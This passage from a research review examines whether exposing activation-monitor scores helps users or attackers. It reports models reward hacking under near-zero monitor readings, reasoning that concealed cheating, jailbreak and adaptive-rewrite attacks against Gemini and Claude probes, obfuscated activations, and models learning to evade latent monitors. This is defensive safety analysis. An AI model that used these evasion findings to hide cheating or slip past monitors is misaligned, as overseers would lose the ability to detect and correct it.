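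This is close to the worry about the MIT validation, which also used what the prompt requested as its standard. The difference between what a prompt requests and what it produces matters a good deal to prompt authors, because they already know what they asked for and want the chart to show what they will get.

#### How well do the probes do?

A deception probe's accuracy depends heavily on the test. On new examples built the same way as the training data, three of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. On the scenarios with identical answers, the best probe reached 0.992. On a second set of 371 scenarios, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie, the best reached only 0.706, meaning it scored a deceptive answer above an honest one about seven times in ten.

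Bajwa and Poesio point out that their training examples resemble the easier set, because in both, the context alone makes an answer deceptive. In the harder set, the honest and deceptive answers are worded differently. Model size probably matters too. They cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whose earlier probe scored 0.964 on the harder set using a Llama model almost nine times as large.

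These figures can be converted to approximate R-squared values for comparison with those above. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the two kinds of answer are equally common, an AUROC of 0.706 corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.13, and the Apollo figure to about 0.62. On the harder set, the small model's best deception probe is therefore much worse than the hallucination reading, and the large model's is slightly better than the 2025 flattery reading. The comparison is rough because one label is yes-or-no and the other has levels, but it suggests how much an author could lose by selecting on a deception score.

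A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truthfulness. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on statements made when the model had been told to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on everything, so the weakness seems to be in the training data and may be fixable. Until someone fixes it in a given product, it is a particular problem for an author writing prompts for a companion chatbot, which is more likely to tell sycophantic lies than any other kind.

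The name on a readout is a poor guide to what it measures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and notes that some that their developers present as deception probes were in effect trained as lie detectors, which look for false statements. A chatbot that misled people by leaving things out might well get a low score on the chart wedge labeled "deceptive".

### Low readings in training runs

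The clearest examples of a low reading alongside bad behaviour come from training, where an algorithm adjusts a model to earn more reward. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a Llama model to write short programs. Each task had one visible test and some hidden ones, and they counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

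To discourage cheating, they subtracted a penalty based on a suspicion score, which estimated how early in its written reasoning the model settled on its final answer. They tried two versions of the score, each with three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

At the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs. Yet the share of programs that cheated was 15.6%, 88.3% and 93.8% with the first version, and 9.4%, 13.3% and 93.0% with the second. The average score was no better a guide. With the second version, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

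The penalty may have done some good, since a run without one ended with a cheating share of 0.984, far above three of the six runs with one. But nobody could have picked out those three from the scores. Testing accuracy in advance gave no warning either, because both versions had passed, with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732 on programs from the run without a penalty.

Three runs per version are too few to say how often this happens, as Zhou and Tao acknowledge, and neither suspicion score was a reading of activations. They also tried an activation probe, but its score was practically zero from the first recorded step in three runs where at least 95 percent of programs cheated. The cause was where they applied the probe, rather than Goodhart's law. They had tested it at the end of the program, but during training they applied it at a later token, where its score hardly varied. The MIT readouts vary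 from prompt to prompt, so they don't have this fault. But a provider could easily introduce it by taking a probe tested on replies and applying it to draft prompts, and authors would then be reassured by scores that stayed near zero.

Google found a similar pattern when it re-examined a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

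Anyone who had tracked only the wording would have thought the model was improving quickly. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages matter less than the two trends going in opposite directions.

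#### How editing a prompt differs

Training changes the model, so it can change the relationship between a score and the behaviour it is meant to track. Editing a prompt doesn't change the model or remove whatever link exists between its activations and its replies. The author can only move to a prompt where that link happens to be weaker.

The pressure is also much lighter. Zhou and Tao's runs had 120 rounds of updates, each of which pushed the whole model towards a better reward. An author makes a handful of edits, chooses the words partly for other reasons, and would probably notice if the chatbot became obviously worse. The cheating share of 0.938 under a zero reading therefore does not predict what will happen to an author with 20 drafts. The 20-draft calculation is a better guide to the size of the author's error, provided that it allows for the drafts being similar.

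Zhou and Tao could tell their runs apart only by running the hidden tests, which were not used in the penalty. An author can similarly set aside a few messages while drafting the prompt, then send them to the finished chatbot and read the replies. For the companion chatbot, one message might be from a user who plans to quit a steady job and put all their savings into a friend's restaurant.

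## How well do deployed monitors withstand people trying to defeat them?

Deployed monitors stop most attacks and slow down the rest, but skilled people still get past them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they tried.

Attackers look for a monitor's errors, which an author redrafting in good faith finds only by accident. A monitor can therefore miss a far larger share of the attacks designed to get past it than of ordinary misuse. Companies test for this by red teaming, which means authorising people or programs to attack a safeguard. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published detailed red-teaming results for activation probes in January 2026.

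### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes classify only the prompt, not the model's reply.

The researchers tested each detector on four kinds of harmless material, including ordinary coding requests and security questions that superficially resemble attacks. They also used five kinds of attack:

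- plain requests that security experts had collected and labelled
- harmful requests placed inside very long prompts full of code
- conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns
- plain requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards)
- plain requests that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rewritten to disguise them.

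A rewrite could get past a monitor by making the request harmless, so the researchers counted a rewrite as successful only if Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the reply that a version without safety training gave to the original request. They call these attacks adaptive. They tuned the attacking model's instructions beforehand, but the model had only one try at each request, because giving it feedback had worked no better than repeated fresh tries.

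The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data and counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They therefore accepted some of the misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The probe selected for further experiments scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3.03 percent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13 percent because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part.

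The table compares it with two other probes and two ordinary language models prompted to act as detectors. The AlphaEvolve probe is named after the automated search system that designed it. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
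| Selected probe | 6.71 | 8.58 | 2.41 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| Same design, different final step | 12.75 | 8.12 | 3.58 | 22.01 | 22.97 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 5.37 | 9.74 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 27.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.09 | 8.58 | 8.74 | 13.51 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.71 | 16.01 | 10.64 | 20.85 | 33.87 |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, and the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. But the probe missed 183 of the 431 rewritten attacks, a rate about five times its miss rate on plain attacks, while Flash missed 89.

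Testing against known jailbreaks did not reveal this. The selected probe missed only 2.41 percent of those jailbreaks, even though its training data contained none. A company that tested only against published attacks could easily conclude that its probe was nearly unbeatable.

Part of the gap between the probe and Flash exists because Flash flags anything to do with security more readily. It flagged about twice as many of the harmless security questions as the probe did. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged exactly as many of those questions as the probe and missed 33.87 percent of the rewritten attacks, so its advantage over the probe is much smaller than Flash's.

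Probes can do better than 42.46 percent. A probe of the same design with a different final step came close to Flash on both measures, but Kramár and colleagues did not select it because its overall results were much less certain. The AlphaEvolve probe had the fewest false alarms in the table and caught more of the rewritten attacks than the selected probe, but it was the worst of the five on multi-turn attacks.

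The researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that significantly reducing that rate is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

These error rates are for research probes. The study informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but it doesn't report how often those miss an attack.

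### Anthropic's layered system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its reply. If the score passes a first threshold, a second classifier also examines the exchange. This classifier is a separate, smaller Claude model that reads the text. The system then combines the two scores:

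$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In an invented example, the system refuses any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe wrongly flags a harmless exchange with a score of +2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so Claude carries on.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. So more than 99 percent of the exchanges that the probe found suspicious went through. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage costs only some extra computation. (The 0.05 percent is not quite a false alarm rate, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.)

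However, an exchange that scores below the first threshold never reaches the second classifier, so an attacker who could push the probe's score low enough would only have to get past the probe and Claude's own training.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming. Their best probe let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed, almost matching the text classifier, and averaging the two detectors' scores worked better than either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe added information that a second text classifier would not have. But nobody had designed these old attacks to beat this probe, and the selected Gemini probe also did well on old attacks.

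#### The red-teaming results

Anthropic then offered outsiders bounties of up to $35,000 to break the finished system. Participants had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

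Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No method got answers to all eight questions.

This is a strong result, but one success is very little data for estimating a rate. In an earlier test, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's previous-generation system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the new test's 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably harder to break than the old one, but this test doesn't settle it, partly because Anthropic also changed the bounties and half of the questions between the two tests.

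The comparison with the system's immediate predecessor is even less certain. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the predecessor in 569,000 attempts. At the same rate, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but they are not, because one person often tries many versions of the same idea.

The people who enter a bounty programme may not be the most capable attackers either. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on most forbidden requests in a subject) for the predecessor. This took substantial effort and automated tools.

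Attacks that get past a monitor can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation of monitors. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one and 32.3 percent under the other. Because the drops differed so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

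Participants received sample questions and the grading criteria, but the paper does not mention showing them the probe's scores. Its results are therefore best read as evidence about a monitor whose scores are hidden from the people who write prompts.

### Why the two sets of results can't be compared

The two studies counted different things, so the gap between 42.46 percent and one in 198,000 does not show that Anthropic's system is about 84,000 times better.

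| | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What the monitor judges | The prompt | The prompt and the reply |
| Detectors | One probe | A probe, plus a text classifier for suspicious exchanges |
| Attacker | A language model with one try per request | Paid people with as many tries as they liked |
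| What counts as a success | One disguised request gets through | One method answers at least six of eight questions in detail |
| Harmless use affected | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts flagged | At most 0.05% of live traffic flagged |
| Result | 183 successes in 431 requests | 1 success in about 198,000 attempts |

How each study defines success probably matters most. Getting one harmful answer to one question on the first try would count as a miss for the monitor in the Gemini study, but not as a success for the attacker in Anthropic's. Anthropic's 198,000 attempts also include every failed draft, and Claude's training to refuse will have stopped some of them before the monitor mattered.

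The Gemini study is good evidence against relying on a single probe, at least for cyberattacks. The selected probe missed two in five disguised attacks, a failure that couldn't have been predicted from its results on plain attacks and known jailbreaks. Anthropic's red teaming shows that a probe can do most of the screening in a system that is very hard to break. It doesn't show how long a single probe would have withstood attack, because the participants never faced one on its own.

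Google's results point towards the same design. Kramár and colleagues passed the prompts that their probe was unsure about, fewer than one in ten, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, but the margins of error were wide, and a lower overall error doesn't necessarily mean that fewer disguised attacks succeed.

### Can the activations themselves be misleading?

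Monitors that read a model's activations can be fooled, though they might seem harder to fool than monitors that read text because an attacker controls activations only indirectly, through words. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) lowered probes' scores while the model's harmful behaviour persisted.

Models might also learn to shift their own activations. Baldelli and colleagues repeatedly showed eight models a safety monitor's score for a fixed sentence. None learned to lower the score, though one managed to raise it slightly. All eight were fairly small, openly available models, so larger ones may behave differently.

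Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler kind of control that needs no feedback. They asked 25 models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as bread. They then tried to detect the concept in nine of the models, using probes set to a 1 percent false alarm rate. In most of the nine, the probes detected the concept nearly every time the model was asked to think about it. When the models were asked not to think about it, the probes detected it 5 to 21 percent of the time.

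The rest may not have been misses. A model can copy a sentence about a crowded bus without thinking about bread, and if that happened, the probe was right to give a low score. A model writing harmful instructions presumably can't avoid thinking about their subject so easily.

The experiment therefore shows that models can suppress a concept they don't need, which is a much weaker result than showing they can hide one they are using. Kowalski and colleagues add that they used only harmless concepts and that their probes had not been trained to resist evasion. The ability was not limited to powerful models, since a small Llama model from 2024 had the highest overall control score and several of the newest models scored near the bottom.

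### Newer systems and outside tests

OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its models in July 2026. The classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes them as one of several safeguards. The models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and other systems scan certain conversations or look for patterns across many of them.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it says it is still strengthening the system against adaptive attacks. In an early test on tasks related to new biological threats, the safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote. That figure covers all the safeguards together and doesn't isolate the contribution of the activation classifiers.

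The cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

For its next major model, Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so fewer were left for the other layers to catch. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks.

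Companies ran all of these tests on their own products. The most useful outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which found that safeguards are improving but experts can still get past them. For some kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

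But the AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse also revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard become a less reliable measure of its strength.

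In spring 2026 the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which is probably about the same attack, reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The attack did not have to get past OpenAI's activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with the next model, GPT-5.6.

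## How much does a visible reading help someone working against a monitor?

A visible reading probably lets someone get past a monitor in fewer tries, but nobody appears to have measured how many fewer. Experiments with other kinds of feedback have found anything from no benefit to a tenfold reduction in tries.

Researchers would have to compare the same attacker with and without a display to measure how much it helps. In Google's tests, 42.46 percent of the disguised requests got past the selected probe, though the model writing them never saw a score. If the same model had got 50 percent past while seeing the probe's scores, the display would account for about 7.5 points and the probe's own weakness for the rest. A success rate measured only among people who can see the score combines both effects, so a weak monitor makes any display look dangerous.

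Some attackers would gain nothing from a display because they can already compute what it shows. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) separates attackers who know how a monitor works from attackers who can also query it. This distinction disappears if the monitor is public and always gives the same output for the same input, because anyone can then build an exact copy and use it to find inputs that will get past the original.

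A skilled person could reproduce the readings in the MIT charts fairly closely at home, because Karny and colleagues have published their code and the Llama models it uses are free to download. But a display for Gemini or Claude would give attackers information they couldn't otherwise get.

### Levels of disclosure

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A response with $k$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which gives the limits below.

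| What the provider discloses | What an author can learn from one draft | Most one response can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what the chatbot's reply reveals | 0 bits |
| Blocked or not blocked | Which side of the threshold the draft is on | 1 bit |
| Four bands, such as low to very high | Roughly how far the draft is from the threshold | 2 bits |
| A number from 0 to 100 | Whether a small edit raised or lowered the score | 6.7 bits |
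| A number for each word | Which part of the draft raised the score | 6.7 bits per word |
| The direction itself | How any draft will score, without asking the provider | No fixed limit |

A provider that blocks a reply tells the author which side of the threshold they are on. To disclose nothing, it would have to act out of sight, for example by saving the conversation for a reviewer. But authors can't always tell whether the monitor blocked a request or the model refused it, so a block is somewhat less informative than it appears in the table.

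The direction is only useful to someone who can also run the model and read its activations. Publishing it therefore gives prompt authors everything they need to compute the monitor's readings if the model is openly available, but it helps them much less if the model is private, because they can't read its activations.

Real displays can show more than one number. The 2025 MIT chart shows eight traits at once, and hovering over a wedge brings up a percentage. If each trait can take any whole percentage towards either end, one chart can carry about 61 bits. A display with a number for each word of a 20-word prompt could carry about 133 bits.

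### Why the useful information is smaller

A response carries the most information when its possible values are equally likely. A flag that goes off once in every 100 prompts carries 0.08 bits on average, because the author can nearly always guess the result. Attackers' drafts set off the flag more often than ordinary prompts do, so attackers learn more from each response than honest authors do.

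The score also has to be informative about something the reader wants to know. Part of any score reflects things like the length of the prompt. If a score and a trait both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the score's information about the trait is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$$

The most accurate reading on the 2025 chart, with an R-squared of 0.90, provides 1.7 bits of information about its trait. The hallucination reading, with an R-squared of 0.34, provides 0.3 bits. A percentage can hold 6.7 bits, so a reader may learn very little about the chatbot from it.

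An attacker needs a prompt that gets past the monitor and still produces a harmful reply. If the display shows the monitor's own score, the attacker can see precisely whether a draft prompt would get past, but can tell much less about what the chatbot would write in response.

Successive drafts also give overlapping information. Resending a prompt adds nothing if the same prompt always gets the same score, and changing one word often adds only a little. When the display scores every word, the scores within a single draft overlap too, because each depends on the words before it. The 133 bits are therefore far more than anyone would get in practice.

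### The minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this kind of information to estimate how long an attack must take. They treat the attacker as someone trying to learn an unknown target from a series of responses. The target might be whether an instruction will produce a harmful reply, or the text of a hidden system prompt. If each response gives at most $I$ bits about the target, and the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failing, the number of queries $N$ is at least

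$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

If each response supplies at most $I$ bits, $N$ responses supply at most $N \times I$ bits, and the attacker can't finish until that total is large enough. An attacker who accepts a 5 percent chance of failure needs $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or 4.32 bits. That takes about 432 queries at 0.01 bits per response and about 43 at 0.1 bits.

Reducing the number of queries from 432 to 43 makes a big difference to a person typing by hand. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to defeat versions of a small GPT-5 model, revising their attacks as they went. They averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task, depending on the safeguards, so 43 queries is an ordinary number for one tester and 432 is about ten times as many. A program can easily send 432 queries, so the reduction matters to automated attackers mainly when the provider limits attempts or closes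 suspicious accounts.

#### Is the formula right?

The formula is more reliable for comparing two displays than for setting a strict minimum number of queries. For example, a response that perfectly reveals a yes-or-no target carries 1 bit of information, so one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of 4.3.

The problem is in the last steps of the proof, which uses a standard result called Fano's inequality. Applied directly to an evenly balanced yes-or-no target, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of about 71 queries if each response reveals 0.01 bits and about 7 if each reveals 0.1 bits. The original formula does hold if the attacker has to identify one of many equally likely possibilities, which means at least 49 at a 5 percent failure rate. In both versions, ten times as much information per response cuts the minimum to a tenth.

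Sending the minimum number of queries also doesn't guarantee success. An attacker could send 432 queries and still have no wording that works, perhaps because none exists. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that, for a yes-or-no target, a well-designed strategy can reach an answer in not much more than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries on average, but that answer might be that the monitor blocks the request.

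### Where extra signals saved queries

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied what the attacker could see and measured how many queries real attacks needed. They used seven language models and three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, obtaining harmful content, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget.

When attackers saw only the model's answers, they needed about a thousand queries. Also showing the probability the model assigned to each possible next token reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. The paper is inconsistent about the overall reduction. Its results section reports that exposing both signals cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, which is the more cautious figure, while its conclusion describes a drop of ten to a hundred times.

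The signals in these experiments were token probabilities and written reasoning, not activation readouts. Both come from the model under attack and can give clues about how close it is to complying, whereas a monitor's score shows how close the monitor is to acting. The experiments can't establish whether that score would be more useful to an attacker, because it is what they need to lower, or less useful, because one number contains far less information than a page of reasoning.

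The saving also depended on how the attacker used the signals. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information available, a graph of queries against information on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1. For attacks that revised each query in light of the last response, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that simply kept paraphrasing the original instruction, they were between −0.32 and +0.26, so extra information did little or nothing to reduce the number of queries. A display would similarly be of little use to someone who doesn't use it to revise their prompts.

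### Where feedback did not help

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that feedback did not save an attacker effort in tests against their own monitor. They gave an attacking model up to ten turns to get each of 100 harmful requests through, and repeated this 20 times per request. After each turn, they told the model whether its earlier attempts had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had then complied.

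They compared this with making the same number of fresh first attempts, each without any memory of the others. If a share $q$ of first attempts succeeds, the chance that at least one of $T$ fresh attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^T$$

For a request where 4 of the 20 first attempts worked, $q$ is 0.2, and at least one of ten fresh attempts would succeed 89 percent of the time. Across the 100 requests, fresh attempts did better than the conversations with feedback at every length from two turns to ten.

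An attacker with no feedback could get through within ten tries 89 percent of the time. If researchers gave an attacker a live display and reported about the same success rate, the display would seem to be a serious danger even if it hadn't helped. Researchers therefore need to compare attackers who have the display with attackers who don't.

In one variation, showing the attacking model some successes and failures from other runs worked only negligibly better than fresh attempts. In another, the researchers had an automated search rewrite the model's instructions to make it succeed more often, which raised the success rate of first attempts from 20 to 26 percent. So feedback on success was of some use to a program that could learn from many runs, though it didn't help a model reading its own history.

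All of this feedback consisted of yes-or-no answers, and the attacking model never saw a probe score, which limits what we can conclude about displays. Suppose a provider blocks anything that scores above 50. Drafts that score 95 and 55 both come back as "blocked", and their author has no reason to prefer one to the other. If the author can see the scores, they know that the second draft nearly passed. Scores let the author rank failed drafts, which flags can't do. This is a good reason to expect scores to help where flags did not, though the experiment didn't measure it.

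There is also some evidence that flags can help. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) showed language models an activation monitor's yes-or-no verdicts on earlier replies. Ordinary models shifted their activations toward evasion, but not enough to escape detection. A model that the researchers had specially trained did escape, and the shift disappeared when they scrambled the verdicts. This isolates the effect of visibility better than any other experiment here, since only the accuracy of the verdicts changed. But the models were altering their own activations, which a person writing a prompt cannot do directly.

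### Word-level scores and full access

Prompt writers would probably find a score for each word the easiest to act on. Karny and colleagues suggest that future displays could highlight the words and phrases that influenced the reading, so that people can connect their language to the chatbot's behaviour. An attacker would also want to know which words influenced the reading. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) predicted that tracing a model's outputs back to parts of its input could help human red-teamers work faster.

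The little evidence available is weak. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) tested whether explanations that identify the words responsible for toxic outputs help red-teamers find prompts that produce them. Prompts based on the explanations produced toxic outputs 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for prompts based on the original offending text. With 100 samples of each kind, the 0.7-point gap is about a third of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The experiment also did not include a monitor for red-teamers to evade.

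*The Model's Tell* (2026) tested detectors meant to stop people extracting a system prompt, and gave an attacker full access to one detector rather than just its reading. When the attacker optimised against that detector, it caught only 8.0 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Adding a second detector that the attacker had not targeted raised the share caught to 97.6 percent, so the second detector must have caught at least 89.6 percent of the same attacks.

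Most of that difference probably comes from which detector the attacker targeted, although the second may also have been better to begin with. When the attacker targeted both, the pair still caught 75.5 percent. These detectors may work quite differently from the probes described earlier, and full access reveals far more than any chart, so the result is best treated as a sign of how bad disclosure can get. It also suggests that disclosing a detector mainly weakens that detector.

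### Live activation readouts

No published study appears to have compared attackers given a live activation score with attackers denied one. The closest work is *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), in which a language model used feedback to repeatedly revise text against an activation probe. The study found consistent weaknesses in the probe, but it did not measure how much of the attacker's success came from the feedback.

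The two MIT user studies can't show how much a visible reading helps an attacker, because nobody in them was trying to lower a score. But the 2026 display would suit a study in which people did try. As Karny and colleagues describe it, selecting an earlier point in a trait's history takes the user to the message that caused the shift, which an attacker would want to find.

A direct test would randomly assign red-teamers to see no reading, a flag, one of a few score bands, or a numerical score. Everyone would work against the same monitor and get the same number of attempts. A grader who could not see the scores would have to judge whether the model's replies were still harmful.

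The test would not need to be very large. Testers in *IH-Challenge* succeeded on 7.1 percent of tasks when the model had both extra training and a monitor. Researchers would need about 300 tasks per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or somewhat more because each tester attempts several tasks. *IH-Challenge* used about 270 per group.

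## When does publishing a score lead people to improve, and when to game it?

People tend to improve when that is the easiest way to get a better score, and to game the score otherwise. Computer scientists have studied this choice mostly through applicants for loans or university places who only want to be accepted. A prompt author who has to get a chatbot past a check before launch is in much the same position.

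Researchers call the problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) introduce it in *Strategic Classification* with an example. The number of books in a family's home is highly correlated with how well a child does at school, so a school could use that number to choose students. But if parents knew, they could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. First, a decision-maker publishes a rule. Then each person, who knows the rule, may change what they submit. Someone who starts with $x$ submits

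$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,[\,f(y) - c(x, y)\,]$$

where $f(y)$ is what the rule's decision on $y$ is worth to them and $c(x, y)$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $y$. In words, they make the cheapest change that gets them accepted, provided that it costs less than acceptance is worth. The decision-maker wants to make the right decision about what each person had *before* the change.

### A toxicity cutoff

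Suppose a provider gives prompts a toxicity reading from 0 to 1 and wants to accept those at 0.5 or below. The readings are accurate before anyone edits, and they are spread evenly along the scale. Passing is worth 1 to each author, and lowering the reading takes effort worth 2.5 per unit, so nobody will lower it by more than 1/2.5 = 0.4.

If the provider publishes a cutoff of 0.5, every author whose prompt scores up to 0.9 can edit it to pass. The provider can allow for this by publishing a stricter cutoff.

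| Published cutoff | Highest starting reading that passes | Harmful prompts accepted | Average editing cost for a harmless author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.4 |

A cutoff of 0.1 accepts all the harmless authors and no one else, but four in five of those authors have to edit prompts that had nothing wrong with them. For an author whose prompt starts at 0.5, the effort of editing is as great as the benefit of passing.

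This works only if edits take enough effort. If lowering the reading by one unit takes 0.5 units of effort, it is worthwhile for an author to lower it by up to 2, which is twice the length of the scale. Everyone can then get a reading of zero, so any cutoff on the scale accepts everyone. In this example, the provider can restore the intended line only if lowering the reading by one unit takes at least 2 units of effort. Language models that rewrite prompts automatically reduce the effort, which brings providers closer to having no cutoff that works.

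The provider also has to know how much authors value passing, which varies from one author to another. Someone who values it at 2 would be willing to lower their reading by as much as 0.8, so they could start at 0.9 and still pass the strict cutoff of 0.1. People who want harmful output may well be among those who value passing most.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of gaming cost, including the price of extra books. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a model of what spammers would lose by changing their reviews. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was well off.

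### When the cheapest edit is a real improvement

The original game treats every edit as gaming because it assumes the right decision depends only on what the person started with. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption, which is reasonable for unread books but often wrong for prompts. An author who deletes "always take my side" may well get a chatbot that flatters less. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for that reason, the provider should accept the new prompt and has no need to tighten the cutoff.

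Whether authors make that kind of edit depends on what else would lower the reading. Suppose an author can get under a flattery cutoff in two ways. They can delete the instruction, which takes 0.05 of effort, or pad the prompt with neutral sentences, which takes 0.1. (Longer prompts got less extreme scores on the 2025 MIT chart, so padding is a plausible trick.)

An honest author who didn't want the flattery deletes the instruction, because that takes less work than padding the prompt. An author who only wants to pass may think the flattery keeps customers coming back. If they count losing it as a loss of 0.2, on top of 0.05 for the work of deleting the instruction, the total of 0.25 is more than the work of padding, so they pad the prompt instead. An author who wants the chatbot to manipulate people has even more to lose by deleting the instruction.

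The provider can change this by changing the score. If padding no longer lowers the reading, the author who only wants to pass has to delete the instruction too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this in 2019. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a decision-maker can choose a scoring rule that leads rational people to put their effort into real improvement.

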